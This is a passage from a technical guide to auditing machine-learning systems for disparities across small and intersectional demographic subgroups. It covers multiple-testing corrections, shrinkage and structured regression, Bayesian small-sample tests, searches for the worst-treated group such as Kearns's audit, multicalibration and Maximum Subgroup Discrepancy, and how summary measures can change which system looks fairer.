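| 8 | 0.80 | 0.05 | – | – | – |

The third group's p-value is slightly above its own limit, but Benjamini–Hochberg still flags the group because the fourth one passes.

Both corrections cause auditors to miss real disparities, and Bonferroni causes them to miss more. Suppose one of 100 groups of 20 people has a true error rate of 20%, double the rate in every other group. Without correction, the auditor has a 37% chance of flagging it. With Bonferroni, the group would need at least eight errors to be flagged, which happens only 3% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the auditor would need about 175 people from the group with Bonferroni, compared with 70 without correction.

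Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict than Bonferroni when a system fails many groups, because each small p-value raises the limit for the next. If the system fails only one group, that group's p-value has to meet nearly the same limit as under Bonferroni. This is a drawback for intersectional audits, which are meant to find lone subgroups with a large disadvantage.

Overlapping groups, such as "women" and "Black women", also complicate correction for multiple tests, because their results are usually not independent. The Bonferroni correction still works, though it may be stricter than necessary. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

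The simplest remedy is to test fewer groups. If the auditor names ten priority groups before looking at the data and corrects only for those, the 10-point gap takes about 120 people to detect. The auditor can still examine the other 90 groups, but should treat any gap found there as tentative until it has been checked with new data. Correction makes most sense when an auditor is about to accuse a system of discrimination. An auditor who is only deciding where to look next may reasonably accept a few false alarms in order to miss fewer real gaps.

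### Borrowing information from other groups

Shrinkage pulls a small group's noisy estimate towards what the rest of the data predict for it. In its simplest form, the prediction is the overall average:

shrunk rate = overall rate + w × (group's measured rate − overall rate)

w = variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + squared standard error)

Suppose a system makes errors on 5 of 20 people in one group, or 25%, and on 10% of people overall. The squared standard error for a group of 20, calculated from the overall rate, is 45 squared percentage points. If the measured rates across many groups of this size have a variance of 70, the correction from Lum and colleagues gives a true variance of 70 − 45 = 25. The weight w is then 25 ÷ 70 = 0.36, and the shrunk rate is 10% + 0.36 × 15 = 15%. For a group of 500 with the same measured rate, the shrunk rate would be 24%.

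*MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses a simpler weight, n ÷ (n + λ), when comparing how stable a model's explanations are across intersectional groups. Here n is the group's size and λ is a number the analyst chooses. Setting λ to 36 gives the same weights as in the example.

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average but can make them worse for unusual groups. In the example, if a group of 20 has a true error rate of 10%, shrinkage reduces the typical estimation error from 6.7 points to 2.4. If the group's true rate is 30%, shrinkage raises the typical error from 10 points to 13, and the average estimate is only 17%. An auditor would most want to find this second kind of group, but shrinkage hides over half of its real 20-point gap.

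### Structured regression

An auditor can make a better prediction for a subgroup by using what the data show about related groups. The results for Black women over 60 might borrow from those for Black people, women and people over 60. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, fit this model to the separately measured rates:

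predicted rate for a subgroup = baseline + sum of (coefficient × feature)

The features include an indicator for each category, such as "woman", and one for each full combination, such as "Black woman over 60". They can also include facts other than demographics, such as the subgroup's average number of hospital stays. The coefficients minimise

sum over subgroups of (predicted rate − measured rate)² ÷ squared standard error + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes

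The first part keeps predictions close to the measured rates, especially for large subgroups. The second part, a lasso penalty, shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The model reproduces the separate estimates when λ is zero and gives every subgroup the same rate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

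They tested the method on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. They trained a model to predict readmission within 30 days and treated its results on 73,988 other admissions as the truth. They then drew 20 samples of 5,000 from these admissions and tried to recover the true results for 32 subgroups defined by race, age and gender. Nearly half the subgroups had fewer than 25 people in a sample, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

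The study compared structured regression with four alternatives on six measures, including selection rate, false negative rate and AUC:

- Separate estimates use only the subgroup's own data.
- Model-based metrics predict the distribution of the system's scores and calculate each measure from that.
- The James–Stein estimator pulls every subgroup towards the average by the same proportion.
- Empirical Bayes pulls small subgroups harder, as in the worked example.

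Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were all much more accurate than separate estimates and model-based metrics, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best on these, and empirical Bayes was slightly better on large subgroups. The paper shows the size of the errors only in charts, but the three methods were close enough that one could reasonably choose between them by ease of use.

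The method did less to reduce uncertainty. Its confidence intervals were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones, a reduction that would otherwise require about 56% more people. Model-based metrics gave even narrower intervals, but these missed the true value too often.

Herlihy and colleagues also studied five commercial speech recognisers, using 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found evidence of an interaction between race and gender. When they averaged each person's recordings first, race and gender still mattered, but there was no longer good evidence of an interaction. An auditor who used only the first analysis could have reported an intersectional effect that the data don't support.

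Structured regression can still hide a distinctive subgroup. In the earlier hypothetical program, which shortlisted 40% of Black women and 60% of everyone else, a model with only separate effects for race and gender would predict 45% for Black women and 55% for Black men. The first figure is too high and the second too low. The indicator for Black women lets the model correct this, but the lasso will probably set its coefficient to zero if there are few Black women in the data. The auditor should therefore publish the separate estimate next to the shrunk one and investigate large differences between them.

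A later method, *SureMap* (2024), can also use data from other organisations. Its estimates were more accurate when it combined several clients' data, and even one extra client helped. This could suit a hiring vendor, which has results from many employers but few applicants from some groups at each. The vendor would still need to check that shrinkage didn't obscure a problem at one employer.

### Choosing a test to fit the group's size

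Ferrara and colleagues keep each subgroup's estimate separate but change the test according to the amount of data. They compare a subgroup's selection rate with that of everyone else. This gives four counts: people selected and rejected within the subgroup, and people selected and rejected outside it. If all four are at least 30, they use a normal approximation. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which works as follows:

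1. Add one imaginary person to each of the four counts. This represents a starting assumption that all selection rates are equally plausible.
2. Draw many pairs of selection rates that are consistent with the resulting counts.
3. Calculate the gap for each pair and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.
4. Flag the subgroup if the interval doesn't include zero.

One subgroup in the census income data contained only two people, both girls under 18 whose race the census listed as "Other", and the model predicted a low income for both. The normal approximation and the bootstrap both gave an interval of −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points for the gap, which is too narrow to justify with two people. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points. For the 1,522 Black people in the same data, the normal and Bayesian intervals were almost identical.

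But the Bayesian method can give odd estimates for such tiny groups. The model gave neither of the two girls a favourable prediction, yet once the method adds two imaginary people to their group, the average estimate for the girls is about 5 points above everyone else's rate. For groups this small, the auditor should report the interval and leave out the single best estimate.

Ferrara and colleagues trained models on the COMPAS and census income data, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. They compared their method with a simple rule that flags any gap over 10 points. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the simple rule flagged a gap in about half of the splits, while their method gave the same result in all of them. For one large census subgroup, their method detected a gap too small for the simple rule to flag.

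The choice of 30 as the cut-off hardly mattered. Across all splits of the census data, the method flagged 1,097 cases with a cut-off of 30 and 1,098 with a cut-off of 10. With a cut-off of 1, which uses the normal approximation almost everywhere, it flagged 1,159.

These experiments show that the methods disagree, but not which is right, because nobody knows the true disparities in the two datasets. Consistent results are also less valuable from a test that can rarely flag a small group. When a system rejects 90% of people overall, for example, this method cannot flag a subgroup of fewer than 35 people for disadvantage, even if the system rejects all of them. The method also tests each subgroup at the 5% level without correcting for the number of subgroups, so an auditor would have to add that correction.

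### What a measure should do when data are sparse

Himmelreich and colleagues approach the problem from ethics as well as statistics. They argue that ordinary fairness measures become meaningless for tiny groups because they treat noisy estimates as facts, and they set three conditions for a replacement:

- Minimal justice: the measure must not set a lower standard for some groups, particularly those that already face injustice.
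- Consistent conceptualisation: the measure must apply one idea of fairness to everyone, without exceptions.
- Incentive compatibility: the measure must not reward a developer for collecting less data or for making predictions it knows are wrong.

Their objections to weighting gaps by group size are based on the first and third conditions. The second condition counts against Molina and Loiseau's guarantee of near-equality in all but a small share of cases.

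Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether the system works well enough for every group, instead of equally well. They calculate a range for each group's accuracy:

accuracy ± 1.64 × standard error

The "optimist" assumes the system is good enough unless the data prove otherwise, and scores it by the lowest upper end of any group's range. The "pessimist" demands proof that it is good enough, and scores it by the lowest lower end. Suppose a system is right about 85% of a group of 1,000 and 75% of a smaller group:

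| Size of the smaller group | Large group's range | Smaller group's range | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% to 87% | 59% to 91% | 87% | 59% |
| 200 | 83% to 87% | 70% to 80% | 80% | 70% |

With 20 people in the smaller group, the optimist's score comes entirely from the large group, even though the smaller group appears to do much worse. Collecting more data lowers the optimist's score and raises the pessimist's. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that a company judged by the optimist's score would therefore have a reason not to collect more data.

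They tested this concern on 18 public datasets by training models with 10% to 100% of the data from the group that determined the score. Both scores tended to rise with more data, which they take as a sign that the optimist's measure may not discourage data collection in practice. But the extra data was also used for training, so the models themselves could improve. When an auditor collects more data on a finished system, the model stays the same, and the optimist's score could easily fall.

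The formula also uses the normal approximation, which is unreliable for the small groups the proposal is meant to help. In one dataset, the pessimistic estimate of accuracy for a subgroup of one person was −11%. A Wilson interval would fix this.

The larger limitation is that a system can meet the minimum without performing equally well for every group. If the minimum is 75%, a system that is 95% accurate for men and 80% accurate for women passes. That may be acceptable for a tool that is safe anywhere above the minimum, but an audit for discrimination still has to measure the gap. For safety-critical systems, the pessimist's score is a useful addition because it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

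### More people, wide intervals or merged groups

Sampling more people from small groups is the only option that adds information about them. A random sample of 5,000 includes about 50 people from a group that makes up 1% of the population. To reach 250, an auditor could expand the random sample to 25,000 or recruit 200 more people directly from that group. An auditor who recruits directly has to weight the results so that the group doesn't count for too much in the overall rate.

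The extra sampling has to target combinations of attributes, because balancing each attribute separately doesn't balance the subgroups. FairFace was designed to be balanced by race, gender and age, but *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* reports that its training set has 2,972 images of white women aged 20 to 29 and only 22 of Middle Eastern women over 70.

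Sometimes an audit already includes everyone available from a group. A hospital that sees 30 Korean patients a year can wait for more data, or combine its records with those of other hospitals that use the same software in a similar way. Until then, it can publish a wide interval for the error rate. An interval of 3% to 30% may not settle whether to use a system, but the hospital would know that the error rate could be three times the average. Any noise added for privacy widens the interval further.

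Merging a small group with a larger one gives a more precise estimate, but only for the combined group, and it can almost completely hide a problem in the small one. Merging is reasonable when there is a good reason to expect the system to perform similarly for both groups, such as when two dialects have nearly identical sounds. The auditor should decide whether to merge before seeing the results, because otherwise it would be easy to hide an embarrassing result by merging. Even if the groups are merged, the report should include the small group's own result with its interval.

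For most audits, the best approach is to recruit more people from a few priority groups and report wide intervals for the rest. Shrunk estimates can help rank the remaining groups for follow-up, but they are weak evidence that any one group is well served.

### Why a non-significant result does not clear a system

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no disparity, and the same data may be equally compatible with a large one. In the earlier example, the auditor had a 63% chance of missing a group of 20 whose true error rate was double everyone else's, even without a multiple-testing correction.

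Roy and colleagues list three possible explanations for an audit that finds no disparity: there is none, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The audit result looks the same in all three cases. In their simulated medical data, the number of significant results tracked the size of the gap much more closely once they divided the gap by the smallest one the test could reliably detect.

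Some methods nevertheless certify a model as fair when there is too little evidence to detect a disparity. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model if the confidence intervals for its disparities contain zero. Testing fewer people widens those intervals, so a model with real disparities is more likely to be certified when the sample is small.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score called "significant excess", the distance between zero and the nearest end of the interval around a performance gap. A 15-point gap with an interval from 4 to 26 points scores 4, but the same gap with an interval from −3 to 33 scores 0 because the interval includes zero. The score avoids exaggerating noisy gaps, but a zero can mean either that a group fares well or that there is too little data to tell. A developer who uses the score to choose between two models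 could therefore pick the one with less test data.

Herlihy and colleagues handled the problem better. They found no significant differences in false negative rates among the 32 subgroups of diabetes patients, but the intervals were very wide. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the model performed equally well for every subgroup.

To clear a system for a group, the auditor must choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and show that the true gap is probably smaller. Suppose the overall error rate is 10% and the auditor will accept up to 15% for any group. A group of 20 can't pass even with no errors, because its Wilson interval reaches 16%. If the group's true rate is 10%, the auditor needs about 360 people for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls below 15%.

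Verdicts can also be unstable when the interval includes the pass mark. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as how precisely the computer stores numbers, with a pass mark of 0.05 for the gap. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark, 6 changed between pass and fail, while none of the other 43 did. A pass that depends on how a computer rounds its numbers is weak evidence that the model meets the standard. The verdicts share some records, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

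## Searching for groups nobody named in advance

The tests described so far start from a list of groups, so an audit can miss that a system fails a group nobody thought to list, such as older disabled men born abroad. Alternatively, the auditor can choose only the axes and have a program search their combinations for the group that fares worst.

The number of combinations grows quickly because a description can use any category on an axis or leave the axis out. Three races and two sexes make (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) − 1 = 11 groups, and each extra yes-or-no question roughly triples the total. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) counts 5,772,124,799 groups from 14 attributes in US census data, including race, age, disability and military service. One of the paper's datasets covers 13,837 people, so there are more than 400,000 possible groups per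 person.

At least 96% of these groups are empty, because each person fits at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 descriptions. But that could still leave over 200 million to check.

### The audit of Kearns and colleagues

An auditor can't demand equal treatment for every possible set of people. As Kearns and colleagues point out, the people a system got wrong are also a group, and any imperfect system fails all of them. The researchers therefore search only for groups that a simple rule can pick out from protected attributes. The rule can be a list of conditions, such as "Black, female and over 60", or a points system. A points system might give two points for being over 60, one for being a woman and one for being disabled, and include everyone with at least two points.

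Each group gets the size-weighted violation score described earlier:

score = group's share of all people × gap between the group's rate and the overall rate

For false positives, the share includes only group members who are actual negatives, and the gap is between false positive rates. The system fails the audit if any group's score is above the auditor's limit.

Suppose a program shortlists half of 10,000 applicants, and the auditor looks at two groups:

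| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 5,000 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 47% |
| Gap from the overall rate | 30 points | 3 points |
| Score | 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 | 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 |
| Extra places needed to close the gap | 30 | 150 |

With a limit of 0.01, the large group's 3-point gap fails the audit and the small group's 30-point gap passes. The score measures how many places a group is missing in total, not how badly the program treats each member. Himmelreich and colleagues therefore object that it sets a lower standard for small groups.

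The statistical reason for the weighting is that a search over millions of groups will always find some tiny ones that fared very badly by chance. If the program rejects all five members of a group, the gap is 50 points, but the score is only 0.00025. Kearns and colleagues proved that one large sample is enough to estimate the scores of all groups in a suitably limited class at once, however small some of them are.

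But sampling error doesn't justify discounting small groups so heavily. In the example, both gaps are about six standard errors, so the evidence for them is equally strong, yet the large group scores five times as high. An auditor who cares about small groups could instead rank groups by the size of their gaps in standard errors, with a minimum group size and a strict threshold to allow for the number of groups searched.

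### Turning the search into a prediction problem

Kearns and colleagues search for the group with the highest score by trying to predict the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. The auditor doesn't need to see the system's other inputs or even know what they are.

The earlier example of cancelling race and gender gaps shows how this works. The program shortlisted 40% of Black women and white men, and 60% of Black men and white women. Neither race nor gender alone predicts its decisions better than a coin toss. But a rule that predicts rejection for Black women and shortlisting for everyone else is right 55% of the time. Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their shortlisting rate is 10 points below average, so their score is 0.025. When a program shortlists half of all applicants, the accuracy of a rule like this exceeds 50% by twice the group's score, so the most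 accurate rule identifies the worst group.

Kearns and colleagues proved that the two problems are essentially equivalent. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, this means no fast method can find the worst group in every dataset, even if the groups are defined by simple lists of conditions. In practice, though, regression and other common methods often solve prediction problems that are hard in theory, and whenever they do, they also solve the audit.

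The researchers tried this on data about 1,994 US communities, using 18 attributes that were mostly about race. One program learned to predict which communities had high violent crime, while another used regression to search for the group with the worst false positive score. Whenever the second program found a violation, the first had to account for it. The resulting models ranged from 12% error with a worst score of 0.025 to 21% error with no unfairness that the search could find. Always predicting low crime would give about 30% error. The experiment was mainly a demonstration, since the records described communities instead of people and the researchers tested the models on the training data.

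*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), by the same team, then tested the method on four datasets. Models trained to be fair on each attribute separately were still substantially unfair to some subgroups. The search usually converged quickly, and fairness improved greatly with little loss of accuracy.

### Multicalibration

Many systems produce a probability, such as a borrower's chance of repaying a loan, instead of a decision. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outcome happens, so that about 20% of the people given a 20% chance of repaying do repay. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. It requires predictions to be approximately calibrated within every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of rules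 can describe, including overlapping groups.

A model can be calibrated for a group as a whole and still miss large differences within it. Suppose 20 people in a community of 100 each have an 80% chance of repaying a loan and the other 80 each have a 10% chance, for an average of 24%. A model that predicts 24% for everyone is perfectly calibrated for the community, but a bank using it will probably refuse the 20 good borrowers. If long employment identifies those 20, and the class of rules includes employment history, a multicalibrated model has to predict about 80% for them.

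The training method works roughly as follows:

1. Start with any set of predictions.
2. Search for a group in which people with similar predictions have a noticeably different average outcome.
3. Move those predictions towards that outcome.
4. Repeat until the search finds no such group.

In the worst case, the search is as hard as the one in the Kearns audit. But multicalibration sacrifices essentially no accuracy, because each correction makes the predictions more accurate overall. An auditor can use the search in step 2 to check a finished risk score without retraining it.

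Multicalibration doesn't give every group the same error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are right, but the dry days had an 80% forecast in the first city and a 20% forecast in the second. Nobody could have told in advance which days would be dry, so the difference doesn't show that the forecaster was unfair. Multicalibration also can't correct biased records. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a model can predict arrests accurately for every subgroup and still be a poor guide to who breaks the law.

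### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

A search by regression may overlook the worst group, so finding no violation is weak evidence that none exists. Němeček and colleagues use a method that can prove it has found the worst group, at least in the data at hand.

Their measure, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD), compares two sets of people, such as those a program accepted and those it rejected:

MSD = the largest value, over all groups, of |group's share of accepted people − group's share of rejected people|

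In the hiring example, the small group has 20 of the 5,000 accepted applicants (0.4%) and 80 of the 5,000 rejected ones (1.6%), a difference of 0.012. The large group makes up 47% of accepted applicants and 53% of rejected ones, a difference of 0.06, which is again five times as large. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) explained this ratio in a follow-up, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, by proving that a group's discrepancy equals its Kearns score divided by (selection rate × rejection rate). The divisor is the same for every group, so both measures pick the same worst group. The objection about small groups therefore applies equally to MSD.

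The amount of data MSD needs grows only linearly with the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially. This is because the error margin depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. With d yes-or-no attributes and at least N people in each set, the guarantee is

true MSD ≤ measured MSD + 4 × √((2d + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For 14 attributes and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires about 104,000 accepted people and as many rejected ones. Doubling the number of attributes raises this to about 193,000. The formula is cautious, and in the researchers' tests the estimates settled down with much smaller samples. But even a margin of 0.05 is four times the small group's discrepancy of 0.012, so the guarantee says little about groups of that size.

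To find the worst group, Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation, a standard technique for problems that combine yes-or-no choices with ordinary numbers. Each attribute value has a switch that adds it to the group's description, and a person belongs to the group only if they meet every condition that is switched on. The auditor sets a minimum group size, which was 10 in the experiments. The solver then looks for the switch settings that give the largest discrepancy.

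The solver can find the worst group without checking every group because it can rule out many at once. For example, if the data include only eight women over 60 and the minimum group size is larger than that, the solver can skip every narrower group of women over 60. In tests on ten census datasets, it almost always found the worst group and proved it was the worst within 10 minutes. The exceptions were 13 runs on three datasets that had both many people and many attributes.

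Matilla and colleagues built the method into their toolkit. In their artificial example, acceptance rates are the same for every race and for every age band, but the method correctly picks out the youngest age band of one race and reports an MSD of 0.111. The program accepts nobody in that group, so 0.111 is the group's share of all the people it rejects, not an 11-point gap in acceptance rates.

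The 2026 follow-up compared the optimisation method with GerryFair, the Kearns team's software, on samples of 50,000 people from five Californian census datasets. GerryFair searches for groups defined by points systems. When the optimisation method searched for the same kind of group, it consistently found ones with notably higher scores, so GerryFair could pass a system that should fail. These tests measured differences in census outcomes, such as who earned over $50,000, not in the decisions of a deployed system.

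Němeček and colleagues still prefer lists of conditions because they are easier to understand. The points system described earlier would combine everyone over 60 and disabled women under 60 into one group, and an auditor would struggle to decide what that group needs.

### Adding conditions that aren't demographic

A system may fail a group only in certain circumstances, such as in poor light. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) searched for these failures in models that predict a person's gender from a photograph. It combined demographic labels with image conditions such as brightness, sharpness and whether the person wore glasses. A computer can measure brightness and sharpness from the picture, so using them doesn't require asking anyone for sensitive information.

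The table shows the accuracy of one widely used model, ResNet-50, on three photo collections.

| | Overall | Worst single image condition | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.34% | 86.59% (bright) | 65.91% |
| FairFace | 92.78% | 83.38% (low quality) | 71.74% |
| CelebA | 98.94% | 89.31% (blurry) | 91.43% |

Aslam and colleagues report a 26-point drop on UTKFace but don't name the worst group or give its size. The smallest group that could have an accuracy of 65.91% has 44 images, 29 of them classified correctly. With 44 images, the 95% Wilson interval for the group's accuracy runs from 51% to 78%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because a group of 44 with average accuracy would score this low only about once in two million tries.

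It is harder to tell how much the image conditions matter, because the paper doesn't give the lowest accuracy among groups defined only by demographics. If the model is less accurate on young children, for example, an audit by age alone might have found most of the gap. Brightness may also partly measure skin tone, because a lighter face makes a brighter picture.

The CelebA results are also inconsistent with a complete search. The worst combination found did better than blurry images as a whole, but when a group is split, at least one part does no better than the whole. The search must have left out blur or dropped small groups that did worse.

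Aslam and colleagues then retrained the models in several ways and repeated the audit. On UTKFace, giving more weight to rare groups raised ResNet-50's worst group accuracy to 74.19% without lowering its overall accuracy. Another method, which focuses training on whichever group is doing worst, narrowed the gap from 26 points to 17, but overall accuracy fell to 89.41%. No method worked best on every collection. Retraining can also change which group does worst. If the original worst group had 44 images, a different group had taken its place, because no whole number of correct answers out of 44 gives 74.19%. Auditors should therefore repeat the whole search after a fix, as well as recheck the group that prompted it.

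### Confirming a group on fresh data

The worst group in a search nearly always looks worse than it is, because the search picks out groups whose measured error rates are high by chance as well as groups the system serves poorly. In the earlier example of 100 groups of 20 people with a true error rate of 10%, the worst group typically has a measured error rate of around 30%, but it would average 10% on new data.

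The simplest safeguard is to split the data at random before searching. The auditor searches one half, writes down the description of the worst group, and then tests that group once on the other half. All of a person's records have to go in the same half, or the second half won't be independent of the first. If the auditor tests five groups on the second half, the multiple-testing correction needs to cover only those five, however many the search considered.

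Splitting the data leaves few people in a small group, but the auditor now knows which group to recruit from. By the earlier calculation, about 70 new people are usually enough to confirm that a group's error rate is 20% when everyone else's is 10%. Recruiting them in a later month or at another site also shows whether the problem persists.

An auditor who can't split the data or collect more can use shuffling as a rougher check. The auditor randomly reassigns the system's decisions among the people, which breaks any link between decisions and attributes, and runs the search again. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how bad the worst group usually looks by chance. If the worst group in the real data looks no worse than that, it is weak evidence of a disparity.

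In their follow-up, Němeček and colleagues trained models on 10,000 people, usually with a limit of 0.01 on the false positive score of any group defined by a list of conditions. On 10,000 other people, the worst scores were slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit. A model that barely passes on its training data will therefore often fail on new data.

### Deciding whether a found group means anything

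A search can find a real gap but describe the affected group misleadingly. Searches that rank groups only by the size of the gap tend to add unnecessary conditions, because random variation can make the gap look larger with each one. The Kearns score reduces this problem by weighting gaps by group size, so an unnecessary condition, which shrinks the group, usually lowers the score.

The auditor can remove one condition at a time to see which ones matter. Suppose a search of the hospital's speech recogniser finds that it gets 30% of words wrong for women over 60 with Caribbean accents who call from mobile phones, compared with 10% for all callers. On fresh data, the results might be:

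| Description | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| All four conditions | 29% |
| Without "women" | 28% |
| Without "over 60" | 27% |
| Without "Caribbean accent" | 12% |
| Without "mobile phone" | 14% |

Sex and age hardly matter, so the auditor should next test everyone with a Caribbean accent who calls from a mobile phone. That group is larger, so the result is easier to confirm. The combination of accent and phone type also suggests a cause, such as training recordings that included few Caribbean speakers on poor phone lines.

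Auditors can also check a finding against neighbouring groups. If a system fails people aged 41 to 50 but works well for those aged 31 to 40 and 51 to 60, the auditor should suspect chance or a quirk in the data. A problem that gets steadily worse with age is more believable.

The auditor can then judge the group by the same tests used to choose axes. Talking to people who fit the description may reveal a cause that is missing from the data.

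A group that seems to have no social meaning may still explain a socially meaningful disparity. For example, RetinaFace's poor performance on bald people partly explained its gap for people with he/him pronouns, but an auditor might dismiss the problem with baldness as a technical fault. Before setting such a group aside, the auditor should check the sex, race and age of the people in it.

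## Interpreting and reporting results for many groups

An audit of dozens of groups produces a table that few people can take in at a glance. As Lum and colleagues point out, a developer may have such a table for each of hundreds of candidate models. Auditors therefore reduce each table to a single number, and how they calculate it can affect which system looks fairer.

### Four summaries of one table

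In an invented example, an employer tests two screening programs on the same 1,000 qualified applicants. Both programs shortlist unqualified people at the same rate in every subgroup, so they differ only in their true positive rates.

| Subgroup | Qualified applicants | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men under 50 | 300 | 60% | 90% |
| White women under 50 | 200 | 62% | 84% |
| White men 50 and over | 150 | 60% | 80% |
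| White women 50 and over | 150 | 58% | 76% |
| Black men under 50 | 100 | 56% | 78% |
| Black women under 50 | 50 | 54% | 76% |
| Black men 50 and over | 25 | 52% | 76% |
| Black women 50 and over | 25 | 48% | 72% |

| Summary | Program 1 | Program 2 | Looks fairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between subgroups | 14 points | 18 points | Program 1 |
| Worst subgroup's rate | 48% | 72% | Program 2 |
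| Lowest ratio (worst rate ÷ best rate) | 0.77 | 0.80 | Program 2 |
| Size-weighted average distance from the overall rate | 2.2 points | 5.1 points | Program 1 |

Program 1 scores better on two of the four summaries, even though Program 2 recognises more of the qualified people in every subgroup. A small gap between subgroups can mean that a program serves all of them about equally badly.

The last summary gives larger subgroups more weight, as Kearns and colleagues' score does. In a fact sheet, the CDC, the US public health agency, gives a similar index and cautions that the decision to weight by size raises questions of equity. For example, if Program 1 missed all 25 qualified Black women aged 50 and over, its weighted figure would rise only to 3.9 points, and it would still look fairer than Program 2. Unweighted summaries, however, can change a lot because of a few people in a small subgroup.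 The worst rate in each column comes from 25 people, so one more success or failure would move it by 4 points.

Ratios also depend on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. A program that recognises 99% of qualified people in one group and 90% in another has a ratio of 0.91, but it misses people in the second group ten times as often. Ratios of error rates are unstable when the lowest rate is close to zero, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* notes. Suppose a face-matching program makes 20 false matches in one group and 1 in another, out of the same number of comparisons. The ratio is 20, but one more false match in the second group would halve it.

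An audit of many groups can publish several summary measures together. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US standards agency NIST, compares the false match rates of face recognition programs across 50 combinations of birth region, age and sex. For each program, it lists the best and worst rates, the ratio between them, the worst rate divided by each of two kinds of average, and two measures of overall spread.

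Health researchers have debated these choices for decades. Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor (2022), in *Summary Measures of Health Inequality*, warn that different summaries can lead to different conclusions about both the size and the direction of an inequality. But *Time trends in ethnic inequalities in child health and nutrition*, a study of 59 low- and middle-income countries, compared 12 combinations of summary and method and found very similar results for each health outcome. An auditor can easily run the same check and use any of the summaries if they agree. If they disagree, the worst subgroup's rate and the overall rate are the safest pair to put first, because together they show when a program has narrowed its gap by doing worse for everyone.

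### The order of the groups

The largest gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Wang and colleagues give the example of three groups with true positive rates of 10%, 20% and 80%. The gap is 70 points, and would stay the same if the middle group's rate were 60%. Swapping the labels "Black women" and "white men" wouldn't change the gap either, although one of those results would be much more worrying than the other because of history.

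They therefore trained models to predict income from the Californian census data described earlier, and ranked Black men, Black women, white men and white women by true positive rate to see which groups came first and last. Rank 1 is the highest rate, and the ranks are averages over five runs.

| Training method | Largest gap | Rank of the subgroup with the lowest base rate | Rank of the subgroup with the highest base rate |
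|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.9 points | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting the data | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Cost-sensitive classification | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Foulds and colleagues' method | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Kearns and colleagues' method | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Combination of models | 18.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Four of the five fairness methods at least halved the gap, but the subgroup with the lowest base rate never averaged better than third.

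With more subgroups, the researchers measured the match between the two orders with Kendall's tau, which is the share of subgroup pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four subgroups make six pairs, so if five agree and one doesn't, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. In one income test, the order by base rate significantly matched the order by true positive rate for five of the six training methods. The best method in that test also depended on which summary was used. Kearns and colleagues' method had the smallest gap, while reweighting had the weakest match with the base rates.

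The match was weaker on some other datasets. The five runs also reused the same census records, so the significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Ranks also ignore the size of a gap, so coming last by a tenth of a point counts the same as coming last by ten points. Wang and colleagues still recommend reporting ranks because they can reveal a small disadvantage that recurs across programs.

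### Why an accurate model can show a gap

Some of this pattern would appear even in a model with no faults. Suppose a program estimates each defendant's chance of reoffending as either 20% or 60%, and a court detains those with 60%. The estimates are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% and detained | 500 | 250 |
| Scored 20% and released | 500 | 750 |
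| Would reoffend if released | 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Would not reoffend, but detained | 200 of 600 | 100 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 50% |

The court applies one standard to everyone, and a score of 60% means the same thing in both groups. Group A has a higher false positive rate only because more of its members score 60%. Moving the threshold doesn't generally remove the difference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate at every shared threshold.

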